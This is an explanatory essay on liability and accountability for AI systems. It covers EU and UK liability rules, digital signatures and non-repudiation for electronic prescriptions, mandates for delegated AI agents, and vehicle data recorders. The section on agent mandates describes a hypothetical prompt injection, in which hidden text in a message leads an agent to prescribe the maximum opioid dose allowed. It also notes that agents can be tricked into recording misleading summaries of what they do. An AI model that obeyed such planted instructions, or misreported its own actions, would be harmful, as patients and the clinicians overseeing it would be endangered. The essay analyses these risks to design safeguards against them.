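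The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it published the formal notice that October (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). Commissioner Jozef Síkela explained that national governments had been very reluctant (Soares, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, 2026). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had also argued that the law would have led to fragmented national rules (IPWatchdog, *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*, 2025). Her criticism is fair, since the draft left each country to define fault for itself, but withdrawing it does not reduce the fragmentation because the rules on proof are now left to each country as well.

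More seriously, Verfassungsblog notes that the draft's preamble suggested excluding harm caused by a human's assessment where the AI system had only given advice. A hospital might have avoided the new rules by having a doctor approve every recommendation, however little she examined them. Bertolini's study *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025) instead proposed strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible. MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) reports that Bertolini considered the original draft worse than no law.

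The withdrawal matters less for deaths and injuries, which the Product Liability Directive covers, than for discrimination or lost money, which it excludes. For safety-critical systems, two gaps remain. A patient injured by a hospital's careless use of a sound product must sue under national law, with whatever help that law gives in obtaining evidence. A victim whose claim against the maker fails because nobody could have discovered the defect must do the same.

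In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating its victims, as Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, told Soares's publication.

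### Britain's insurer-first scheme

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, people injured by a self-driving car do not have to prove a defect. Goudkamp, a legal scholar, notes that the liability rules took effect in April 2021 everywhere in the United Kingdom except Northern Ireland. They apply to vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. According to the government's explanatory notes, the reason for the scheme is that a victim without other insurance might otherwise have had to sue the manufacturer if a car's own failure caused a crash.

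Suppose such a car is driving itself when it hits a cyclist. To claim against the car's insurer, he has to show that the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident. The insurer pays him, but pays less if he was careless himself. It also pays the person in the driver's seat if she was hurt, although ordinary compulsory insurance would not cover a driver's own injuries. She gets nothing if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car drive itself when that was inappropriate.

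The insurer can then recover its money from anyone else who was liable to the cyclist, such as the manufacturer. It can do this much more easily than the cyclist could, since it can hire engineers and may see the same fault in dozens of claims. But it must prove its case under ordinary law, and Britain has so far not adopted the EU's new presumptions. If the insurer fails, it will probably pass the cost on through higher premiums. The 10,000 users in the earlier example would then be paying their €500 each, and the maker would have no reason to fix the flaw.

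Recovery therefore depends on good records. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* notes that the 2018 Act has no rules on what data a vehicle must capture or who may see it, though the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds duties to share data.

### Insolvency, contracts, proof and punishment

A company may be unable to pay damages. If the maker in the incentive example has only €1 million, it can lose no more than that, so it has little reason to spend €2 million on a repair, even if it could borrow the money. The Product Liability Directive lets victims of a foreign maker sue the importer, but it does not require manufacturers to buy insurance, and it leaves countries to decide whether to set up funds for the victims of insolvent ones. It would be better to require insurance before the product goes on sale, as the European Parliament proposed for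 robots in 2017, according to CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*. Premiums would have to reflect each maker's safety record, or insurance would weaken the incentive to make repairs.

Companies can also use contracts to shift risk back to users. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear losses caused by its AI agent. For deaths and injuries, the Directive stops a maker from using a contract to avoid liability to the injured person. The British Act similarly stops insurers from excluding their liability, with limited exceptions such as an owner's failure to install critical updates. But the Directive protects only the injured person, so a pump maker could still offer a discount to a hospital that promised to reimburse any compensation the maker had to pay. The patient would still be compensated, but the hospital would bear the loss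 even though it cannot change the software. Regulators could prevent this by banning such promises as a condition of approval.

Some victims will fail to prove a defect even with the presumptions. A single death does not show that a car is defective, so the parents of the girl on the bicycle could well lose a product liability claim despite seeing all the maker's records. An insurer-first scheme would probably pay them, because they would only have to show that the car caused the accident. New Zealand goes further, with a public scheme that compensates nearly every kind of accidental injury without proof of fault. In exchange, victims generally cannot sue for compensation, which gives manufacturers less reason to repair their products.

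The hardest objection to answer is that punishing a company may not punish anyone who works there. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived regulators about flight-control software involved in two 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people. Most of the money was compensation for airlines. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. Shareholders, most of whom knew nothing about the software, bear much of the cost of such penalties.

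A British court that convicts a company of corporate manslaughter can fine it, order it to correct the failings behind the death and make it publicise its conviction. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Britain's 2024 Act may also require a company to nominate someone to be responsible for the safety information it gives the government. That person can commit an offence if the information is false, unless she took due care. This is fairer than making her answer for every crash, because she can check what the company tells the government but cannot control each car. The arrangement works only if she is senior enough to see the test results and to overrule colleagues who want to leave something out. A junior manager without that authority could be blamed for omissions she had no power to prevent.

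## Non-repudiation: proving that a particular person authorised an action

Non-repudiation means having evidence that defeats a person's denial that they authorised an action. A company can nominate someone to answer for its safety information, and a clinic can make a doctor approve every opioid prescription, but either person may later deny having approved anything. Without evidence of the approval, a court or medical board has little basis for holding that person responsible.

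The glossary page *non-repudiation*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists about a dozen definitions. One, from NIST's catalogue of security controls, is "protection against an individual who falsely denies having performed a certain action", such as approving information or sending a message. Another, from its digital signature standard, adds that a third party must be able to verify where the data came from and that nobody has altered it. *Non-repudiation*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, explains that this third party was not present at the time and trusts neither side. The word "falsely" matters because a doctor should still be able to say truthfully that a thief used her credentials.

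Suppose a pharmacy dispenses 30 mg oxycodone tablets and the doctor says she prescribed 5 mg ones. Safeguards weaker than non-repudiation may not settle who is right. An integrity check can show that the prescription has not changed since the pharmacy received it, but not who wrote it. Authentication can satisfy the pharmacy that the message came from the doctor. But if they authenticate messages with a shared secret key, the pharmacy could have written the message itself, so the check cannot prove to a judge that the doctor wrote it. The clinic's log may record that the doctor approved 30 mg at 14:02, but if an administrator can edit the log, relying on that entry means trusting the administrator.

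*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines a higher standard for logs of AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. Each entry has to bind together the agent's identity, its inputs and outputs, and the action's place in the sequence. If anyone, including the company that runs the agent, later alters any of these, an outside verifier can detect the change and identify the entry. A carmaker that holds the only record of who was driving faces the same demand to prove that it hasn't edited the record.

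### How a digital signature works

A doctor who signs digitally has two mathematically related keys. She keeps the private key secret, usually on a small device, and anyone may have the public key. Signing and checking a prescription takes three steps:

1. Her software computes a hash of the prescription, which is a number of fixed length. Changing one digit of the dose gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same one.
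2. Her device combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature.
3. The pharmacy's software computes the hash of the prescription it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

RSA, one of the methods that NIST approves, works with remainders. In a toy version, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the hash is 4, the signature is the remainder when 4⁷ is divided by 33:

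4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16

The signature is therefore 16. The pharmacy reverses the calculation with the public key:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4

This gives back 4, the hash of the prescription. If someone had changed the dose on the way, the pharmacy's software would have computed a different hash, say 9, and the check would have failed. The pharmacy can run this check without knowing the private key, 7. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key, so real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits. Real systems also pad the hash before signing it.

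The pharmacy can therefore check the doctor's signature but cannot make one. With a shared secret key, it could do both. The public key is only a number, so the pharmacy also needs to know whose it is. A certification authority checks the doctor's identity and signs a certificate that links the key to her name.

The time of signing matters if the key is stolen. Suppose a thief takes the doctor's device on Wednesday, and the doctor has her certificate revoked on Thursday. The prescription she signed on Tuesday should still count, but the thief could set a computer's clock back and sign another with Tuesday's date. To prevent this, a timestamping service signs the hash together with the time on its own clock. A prescription with no timestamp from before the theft is then suspect.

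### What a valid signature leaves unproved

A valid signature proves that a particular private key signed a particular text. As IEEE points out, the mathematics binds the signature to the key, not to a person. The doctor may have lost the device, or someone may have forced her to use it. Malware may have shown her 5 mg on the screen and sent 30 mg to be signed. She may also have signed the prescription without reading it, or misunderstood it.

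Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of non-repudiation in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of how software agents get permission to act. Key-holder non-repudiation, which shows that the holder of a key produced a signature, is reliably achievable. Intent non-repudiation would also show that a human understood and intended the specific effect, and they regard this as an open problem.

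So a signer can always deny something, and the law has to decide who must prove what. IEEE notes that the European Union's eIDAS regulation and similar statutes allocate the burden of proof and allow signatures to be challenged. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security — Non-repudiation*, says that non-repudiation is possible only within a clearly defined security policy and its legal environment. The American rule for controlled drugs is an example of such a policy, because it specifies what the doctor must see and do before her signature counts.

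### The American rule for controlled drugs

The rule covers drugs with a potential for abuse, including opioids, and affects many prescriptions. According to CMS, the agency that runs the public insurance programme Medicare, federal law generally requires electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs under Medicare's drug plans.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010), an approved organisation must check a doctor's identity and issue her credentials through two separate channels, such as email and telephone. Two people must then act before the prescribing application lets her sign prescriptions. In a private practice, the second person must be registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and use their own credentials.

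She then signs as follows:

1. She opens a list of prescriptions for one patient. The screen shows the patient's name, the date, the drug, its strength, the quantity and directions, and her own name and registration number.
2. She marks each prescription that is ready to sign. If anyone changes these details afterwards, she must review and mark it again.
3. While all this remains on the screen, the application tells her that authenticating will legally sign the prescription, and that only the practitioner named above may do it.
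4. She authenticates with two of three factors: something she knows, such as a password; something she is, such as a fingerprint; or something she has, which must be a device separate from the computer. The rule calls this device a hard token.
5. The application digitally signs the record, adds the time and archives it. Any later change to the required information cancels the prescription.

The legal signature is the fourth step, and the cryptographic signing comes after it. Unless the doctor uses her own private key, the key belongs to the application, and the cryptographic signature shows only that the clinic's software signed the record. A court then has to rely on the software's access controls and audit trail for evidence that it was the doctor who authenticated.

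That falls short of evidence that a third party can check without trusting either side. The rule partly makes up for this by requiring an independent auditor or certification organisation to examine the application. The application must also prevent changes to its audit records and send the doctor a monthly list of the controlled drugs prescribed in her name. If she discovers a prescription she did not sign, she has one business day to tell the DEA. This is a sensible check, but the rule does not require her to read the list.

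The rule does not stop software from drafting the prescription, as a secretary would, and the doctor who signs is still responsible for it. But only a practitioner with a DEA registration, or an exemption from it, can issue the prescription, and software can have neither. Nor can software sign with the doctor's token, because the on-screen statement at the third step reserves authentication for the named practitioner. This answers a company that might argue that software is not a person, and so is not covered by the ban on letting "any other person" use the token. The rule does not cover ordinary drugs, so it does not prevent experiments like Utah's, in which software renews some prescriptions without a doctor.

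The rule dates from 2010, which is old for a technical standard. Biometric Update's *DEA reopens 2010 rule on e-prescriptions for controlled substances* reported in 2020 that the DEA had acknowledged newer guidelines on checking identity and was asking whether doctors used phones as tokens. The text in force in August 2026 still cited the older guidelines. DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), a rule on remote prescribing that takes effect in January 2027, adds items to some prescriptions but does not amend the rule on signing.

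### The FDA's rule on electronic signatures

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more general rule, Part 11, for electronic records that its regulations require. These include many of drug and medical device manufacturers' test and production records. For the infusion pump in the earlier sections, Part 11 would govern the manufacturer's records of how it tested the sensor mounting.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) requires controls that prevent signers from readily denying that a record they signed is genuine. Each signature must be unique to one person, and the company must verify that person's identity before assigning it. The company must also link each signature to its record so that nobody can easily move it to another record, and have written policies that hold people accountable for what they do under their signatures.

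Unlike the controlled-drug rule, Part 11 also requires each signed record to state what the signature means, for example review, approval, responsibility or authorship. If an engineer signs the pump's test report as its author and her manager signs to approve it, an investigator knows to ask the engineer about the measurements and the manager why the company thought the results were good enough.

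Companies must also certify to the FDA that they intend their electronic signatures to be as binding as handwritten ones. In FDA's *Letters of Non-Repudiation Agreement*, the sample letter for a whole company covers its "employees, agents, or representatives". The letter stops the company from arguing later that its electronic signatures were not binding, but it does not show who signed a given record. The word "agents" surely means people here, because Part 11 ties every signature to one individual.

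### Forty prescriptions in two minutes

Suppose software drafts opioid prescriptions for forty patients, and a doctor signs them all in two minutes. One prescription is for ten times the intended dose, and the patient who takes it dies.

The controlled-drug rule makes this difficult because a doctor may sign several prescriptions with one authentication only if they are all for the same patient. She would have to authenticate forty times, about once every three seconds, which would be nearly impossible with a typed password but perhaps feasible with a fingerprint and a token already plugged in. Part 11 is more lenient. After the first signature in a continuous session, an engineer can sign further records on any subject with one component, such as her password.

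If the doctor manages it, her signatures are valid, since the rule sets no minimum reading time, and she cannot credibly deny having authorised the fatal dose. English contract law treats people who sign without reading similarly. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner had signed an order for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, and the court held her to it. But the other party to a contract mostly needs to know that the signer agreed, whereas a patient needs the doctor to have thought about the dose, and a signature is poor evidence of that.

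The audit trail is better evidence, and here it counts against her. The application must record when she marked each prescription as ready and when she signed it. Its clock may be wrong by up to five minutes, but that hardly affects the intervals between entries. If the log includes seconds, it will show that she could not have read what she signed. A medical board could use the log to discipline her even if all forty doses had been correct.

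Whether she deserves all the blame depends on who set the pace. If she rushed because she wanted to leave, she had the authority, information, competence and time to catch the error and chose not to use them. If the clinic gave her two minutes for forty patients, its managers took away the time she needed, and the same timestamps are evidence against them. A clinic could check whether its doctors read the drafts by occasionally planting a wrong dose and stopping it before it reached the pharmacy.

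### A shared token

Suppose the doctor goes on holiday and leaves her token and password with a nurse, who uses them to prescribe oxycodone for a patient in pain. Every technical check succeeds, and the record names the doctor as the prescriber even though the nurse issued the prescription.

The rule deals with this by making the doctor accountable for her credentials as well as her prescriptions. She must keep sole possession of the token and can lose her registration if she fails to secure it. She can truthfully deny the prescription only by admitting that she broke this rule. Few doctors will want to do so, which ordinarily makes the signature better evidence of who prescribed. But the rule also gives the doctor and the nurse a shared reason to keep quiet, and if they do, investigators may never learn who chose the dose.

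A doctor whose token is stolen has one business day from discovering the loss to report it. If she doesn't, the authorities may hold her responsible for whatever the thief prescribes. This seems fair because, although she can't control what the thief prescribes, she can report the loss.

Part 11 requires companies to set up signatures so that using another person's takes at least two people working together. This protects well against a lone forger, but it does not stop a doctor and a nurse who agree to share a signature, because they are already two people working together. Requiring a fingerprint would help more, since a doctor who goes away cannot leave it with the nurse. The controlled-drug rule accepts a fingerprint as one of the two factors but does not require one, so a clinic can rely on a password and a token, both of which a doctor can lend.

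### An AI agent with a delegated key

A doctor could also give her credentials to an AI agent and tell it to handle her repeat prescriptions. As with a shared token, the agent's signatures would be indistinguishable from hers, so nobody could tell which prescriptions she had seen.

Recent proposals avoid this by giving the agent a separate identity and having a human sign a statement of what it may do. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) want third parties to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a particular human, and that this human has permitted the action. They imagine an agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with a physician's ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a physician and gives it a video assessment, which it cannot process. The agent gives its standard warning that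 it did not use all the information, but the physician overlooks it. With information about the agent's limits, the portal could have asked a human to watch the video.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes such a signed statement, or mandate. The mandate lists the actions the agent may take, the services it may deal with, the actions that need fresh human approval and an expiry date. The human signs it with an ordinary passkey, the kind people use to log in to websites. Each time the agent acts, the signed record shows separately whether the action was within the mandate and whether a human approved that specific action. If a human did, the record includes that person's signature over the details of the action.

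A mandate can also limit how much an agent does and for how long. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission then lapses, but she remains the accountable owner. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes single-use credentials, which the system issues only after checking both the transaction and the running total against the agent's limits. For prescriptions, this could stop an agent from using the same permission for thirty tablets at two pharmacies.

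The evidence gets harder to follow when one agent passes work to another. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a chain that starts with a record of what the human authorised. Each handover adds a signed entry that covers all the earlier ones, so changing any entry later breaks the chain from that point on. But in the first version, all the signatures use the key of whoever issued the original record, which could be a company. The issuer either signs on the agents' behalf or shares the key with them, so that any of them could forge the doctor's authorisation. Either way, the signatures do not independently prove which agent acted, or that the doctor signed anything herself. Dalugoda plans separate keys for the next version.

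Little of this is in general use. Dalugoda cites a 2025 index of 30 deployed agent systems, of which only one signed its requests cryptographically. Surapani and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 28 per cent of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. In February 2026 NIST asked the public how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation with non-repudiation, in the draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST has released a summary of the replies and is still taking comments, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

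Even a perfect chain would not let an agent issue prescriptions for controlled drugs under a standing mandate. The doctor has to authenticate while the particular prescription is on her screen, and when she signs a mandate on Monday, the prescription that the agent writes on Wednesday does not yet exist. If she approves that prescription on Wednesday, with the details and the legal statement in front of her, she may well satisfy the rule, provided the application meets the rule's other requirements. But then she has signed and issued the prescription herself, and the agent has only drafted it. The chain would add a useful record of where the draft came from.

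Part 11 is slightly more open to signing by an agent, because its definition of an electronic signature includes one that an individual has "authorized". A company might argue that a signed mandate authorises whatever signatures its agent applies, but this would probably fail because only a signature's genuine owner may use it. An engineer could instead sign the agent's reports herself and state the signature's meaning as "responsibility", without claiming to have reviewed them. The FDA probably would not accept that where its regulations call for approval.

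A chain of signatures can be enough when a company is answerable for an action. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that a signature can show that a legal entity authorised a bank transfer, even if nobody can say which copy of an AI system made it. A company's signature is not enough for a prescription, because the pharmacist needs to know which doctor prescribed. *Mandato* (2026) proposes tying mandates to qualified electronic signatures, which EU law treats as equivalent to handwritten ones, but it offers only a plan for testing the idea. Such a signature would give the mandate legal force, but it would not mean that the doctor had signed each of the agent's acts.

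Legislators could change the rules to accept mandates. One precedent is the standing orders that doctors sign to let nurses give vaccines to anyone who meets set criteria. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, under common law, an agent needs the principal's permission to pass on authority, except for purely ministerial acts, which involve no judgement. An AI agent is not an agent in law, so the doctrine does not apply directly, but it suggests which tasks a mandate could cover. Copying a drug's name on to a form is ministerial, but deciding that a patient needs more oxycodone takes judgement. *Delegation Rights* (2026) similarly requires separate confirmation for legally binding submissions and medical communications, and a prescription is arguably both.

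Suppose legislators did allow it, and a doctor signed a mandate for an agent to manage one patient's pain with up to 40 mg of oxycodone a day. A message to the clinic contains hidden text that instructs the agent to prescribe the maximum, and it does. Every signature is valid and the dose is within the limit. Dalugoda accepts that his protocol cannot detect an agent that has been tricked into recording a misleading summary of what it is doing. Surapani and colleagues argue that more cryptography cannot close this gap, and that the remedy is either to have a human approve consequential actions or to prove formally that an action falls within the original instruction. A formal proof is easy here because the dose is within the limit, but it would not show that the dose was right for this patient. The doctor can fairly be held accountable for setting the limit, and the chain proves that she set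 it, but no licensed clinician assessed the dose before the agent prescribed it.

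## Records that show whether a human or a machine was in control

A driver who takes the wheel from an automated system doesn't sign anything to record the handover. If the car crashes a moment later, she may remember the system driving while the manufacturer maintains that she was. Who pays, and whether she is prosecuted, can depend on whether she or the system was driving in a particular second. The best evidence is usually in the car's own computers. *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (SAE International, 2021) warns that without a human driver, the automated system could be "the only witness" of a collision.

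A car's manufacturer designs its computers and often holds the only readable copy of their data. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla told the claimants for years that it could not find the Autopilot data from the crash. The claimants then hired an expert, at a cost few victims could afford, who recovered traces showing that the car had sent the data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the collision. Tesla acknowledged having the data but denied hiding it deliberately. The claimants used it at trial to reconstruct what Autopilot had detected.

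### Crash recorders, the DSSAD and flight recorders

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. Cars that drive themselves also need a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records when the automated system was driving and when control passed to or from a human. The DSSAD differs a good deal from an aircraft's "black box", though *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research company TRL, compares the two.

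| | Crash event data recorder | DSSAD | Flight recorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Speed, braking, seat belts and force of impact | Changes of control with their times, and images and sensor data around a collision | Hundreds of flight measurements, including autopilot status, and cockpit sound |
| What triggers it | A sudden change of speed, or an airbag firing | Each change of control, and collisions | Nothing: it records throughout the flight |
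| Who may read it | In the EU, authorities researching accidents; in the US, the owner, or others with consent or a court order | Whoever national law allows, through a standard interface | Accident investigators, and courts only in limited circumstances |
| How it is protected | Built to survive standard crash tests | Safeguards against unauthorised access and manipulation | An armoured case that survives fire and deep water |

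The crash recorder is a poor guide to who was driving because it is designed to show how the car moved and how hard it hit something. The UN rules for these recorders, published on EUR-Lex, leave out the date, time and location of the crash and any information about the driver. This protects privacy but prevents anyone from matching the readings to another device's clock. The recorder typically records speed twice a second, so a car at 130 km/h covers 18 metres between readings. In March 2026 a UN working group chose ten readings a second for the next version, although manufacturers objected to the burden, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

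A flight recorder doesn't need a trigger to capture an emergency, but it can record over what investigators need. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in January 2024, the crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder in time. It kept only the last two hours of sound, so the recording of the emergency was lost. Flight recorders survive crashes far better than any recorder in a car. Investigators could read those from Air France Flight 447 after nearly two years at the bottom of the Atlantic. For cars, GlobalAutoRegs lists a Dutch proposal from November 2026 for a new working group to study how crash data could survive a fire.

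A recorder's purpose also affects its design. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that the DSSAD was mainly for monitoring safety and identifying when the system was in control, although courts could also use its data to decide liability. Engineers comparing thousands of journeys can tolerate a clock that is a second out, but an error of that size could matter in a driver's trial.

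### The recording duties in the 2026 UN regulation

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted global rules for automated driving systems. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the rules to provide data that matters to insurers and enforcement authorities. The rules come in two parallel texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others let manufacturers certify their own. Regulation 185, the text for countries that approve vehicles, is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object.

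The DSSAD duties are in an annex, which grew out of a guidance document. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises what the recorder has to log with a time:

- a person or the system switching automated driving on or off
- the car leaving the conditions for which its makers designed the system
- fallback responses, such as the system bringing the car to a stop

A collision also makes the recorder save a continuous series of data on the vehicle's movement and its sensors. Camera images are mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, following a correction described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Because the car cannot predict a crash, it has to keep the latest few seconds of images in a constantly overwritten temporary memory and save them when the trigger occurs.

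A vehicle at 130 km/h travels about 250 metres in seven seconds, so seven seconds of images should usually show how a hazard came into view. But if the images are blurred, they may not show whether the software should have recognised a child on the road. Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026) described the necessary resolution as still under debate in June.

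UNECE's earlier *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers automated lane-keeping, the kind of Level 3 system that BMW sold. It requires timestamps in whole seconds, accurate to within one second. It leaves retention to national law, but a note recommends storage for 2,500 timestamps, or about six months of use. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. Investigators must be able to retrieve the data after a severe crash, even if the car has lost its main power supply.

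Germany's Road Traffic Act requires data showing whether the driver or the automated system was in control of a car to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. After an accident, the car's keeper must also arrange for the data to go to anyone who needs it to bring or defend a claim. This is a good rule because it gives an injured cyclist a way to get the data without relying on the manufacturer's goodwill.

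Draft guidance on the new UN rules is also meant to let people other than the manufacturer read the data. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the manufacturer stores it in the car or elsewhere. The car's display must show when someone has activated or deactivated the system, but data protection rules may restrict access to the exact times. A list without those times would be of little help to a driver accused of causing a crash.

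According to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft global rules also protect the data against unauthorised access or manipulation. This should keep out thieves and car owners who want to hide evidence, but it offers less protection against the manufacturer, whose engineers are normally authorised to work on the system.

### The suppliers' complaint

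Car parts makers welcomed the UN rules but objected to the amount of data they would have to handle. *Shaping the standard*, from the European suppliers' association CLEPA, warns that requiring "excessive or non-essential data retention" could inflate cloud storage costs and overcomplicate vehicles.

The complaint is weak for images of crashes. If a car has eight cameras and each produces compressed video at 5 megabits a second, 14 seconds of images take up

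8 × 5 × 14 ÷ 8 = 70 megabytes

which costs almost nothing to store. Uncompressed images or laser scans would take up far more space, and so would a requirement to save data whenever the car brakes hard. CLEPA would have a stronger case if it named the data it considers non-essential.

Privacy is a better reason for restraint, since the cameras also film people who have nothing to do with the crash. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, told regulators there that the global rules might put individual privacy and confidential business information at risk. These risks are reasons to control who sees the data, but not good reasons to let only the manufacturer see it.

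### One second at 130 km/h

Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h, or about 36 metres a second, hits a stalled van on a motorway. The car's log shows that the driver took the wheel at 14:02:10.0, and a motorway camera shows the impact at 14:02:10.5. She appears to have been driving for the last half-second, or 18 metres. But if the car's clock was one second slow, she took over at 14:02:11.0, half a second after the impact, and the system was driving when the car hit the van. Regulation 157's one-second tolerance allows this error.

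Timing a change of control and a collision on the same clock shows which came first. If the clock is wrong, both times shift together and the order stays right. Regulation 157 requires the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) to log collisions that the car detects and to preserve the order of entries with the same timestamp. But a car may not detect that it has clipped a cyclist, and investigators then have to rely on an outside clock to time the collision.

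A log can put events in the correct order and still not show how long the driver had control before a crash. If it records times in whole seconds, with a takeover at 14:02:10 and a collision at 14:02:11, the real gap could be anything from almost zero to almost two seconds, in which a car at about 130 km/h travels up to 72 metres. Drivers typically need a few seconds to take over, so it would be unfair to hold the driver solely answerable because she was in control at the moment of impact. When the car asked her to take over matters at least as much as who had control at impact.

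The start of a handover is hard to define. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a road safety group argued in September 2026 that the UN text does not make clear when a handover started by the system begins. If a car tells its driver at 14:02:00 that her exit is coming up, starts handing over at 14:02:08 and crashes at 14:02:11, the manufacturer could claim that she had eleven seconds' warning, while she would say three. They want the rules to specify that an advance notice does not start the handover, which would support the driver's account.

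The same group proposes that control should pass gradually. The system would reduce its steering and braking as the driver took over, and could increase them again if the car became unsafe. This is probably safer than an abrupt switch, but the driver and the system would share control for a short time. The log would therefore have to show what each was doing, as well as whether the system was on or off.

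### Deactivation before a crash

China's draft traffic law would hold manufacturers responsible for violations that occur while an automated driving function is active, which would give them a reason to want the function off when a crash happens. Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on the provisions, warned in Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026) that manufacturers can deactivate their systems and could tamper with them after an accident to avoid liability. He called for clearer rules on tampering and on how long companies must store data.

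Zheng was describing a risk, and a system can switch itself off just before a crash for innocent reasons, such as detecting a situation it cannot handle. In 2022 American regulators examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than a second before impact. A log of who was in control at the moment of impact would therefore have recorded the driver in many of those crashes, though the timing does not show that Tesla was trying to avoid blame.

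One way to deal with last-second deactivation is to check whether the system was in use shortly before the crash, not only at impact. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 assistance, and its order has covered systems in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. In 2026 it sought to renew the reporting rules in a streamlined form. A court could similarly treat a system as still in control for several seconds after it disengaged by itself. Manufacturers would then gain little from a last-second deactivation, though they could still gain from altering the log.

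### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and major changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. These duties take effect on the same postponed dates as the rules on human oversight.

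The Act specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified it. Article 12 has no such list for the infusion pump in the earlier sections. Its manufacturer could perhaps comply by logging every dose and alarm without recording which nurse silenced the alarm, although that information would be very important to an investigator.

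Six months is also short, because a family in England normally has three years to sue over a death. The husband of the woman in septic shock could begin his claim after eight months and find that the hospital had lawfully deleted the log. Hospitals should keep the data from any serious incident until the time limit for a claim has passed.

When the Commission writes new rules for cars, it must take Article 12 into account but need not consider the six-month minimum. Article 12 also does not require a particular clock accuracy or a way to detect whether a provider has edited its own log.

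### Making later changes detectable

A hash chain can reveal such edits. The recorder combines each new entry with the hash of everything before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. In a toy version, H multiplies the previous hash by 5, adds the entry and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose the car asks the driver to take over at second 7, she does so at second 11, and the car crashes at second 12. Starting from zero:

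h₁ = 7

h₂ = 5 × 7 + 11 = 46

h₃ = 5 × 46 + 12 = 242 = 2 × 97 + 48

The final hash is 48. If someone changes the recorded takeover time to second 10, the second hash becomes 45 and the final hash becomes 43, so anyone who knows the final hash should be 48 can detect the change. In this toy version, a forger could restore the final hash to 48 by also changing the recorded crash time to second 17. Real hash functions make it practically impossible to find such a combination.

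A manufacturer that holds the whole log could change one entry and recalculate every hash after it. To prevent this, the car could send its latest hash to an insurer or regulator once a minute. The hash is only a few dozen bytes long and would reveal essentially nothing about the journey, which would avoid most objections about privacy and trade secrets. The last minute before a crash could still be altered, so the car should also send a hash as soon as it detects a collision.

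A hash can prove that a log has changed, but it cannot restore a deleted log. Restoring it requires a third party to hold a full copy, which costs more and gives more people access to sensitive images. A reasonable compromise would be to deposit hashes of all the data and full copies only of the data around collisions.

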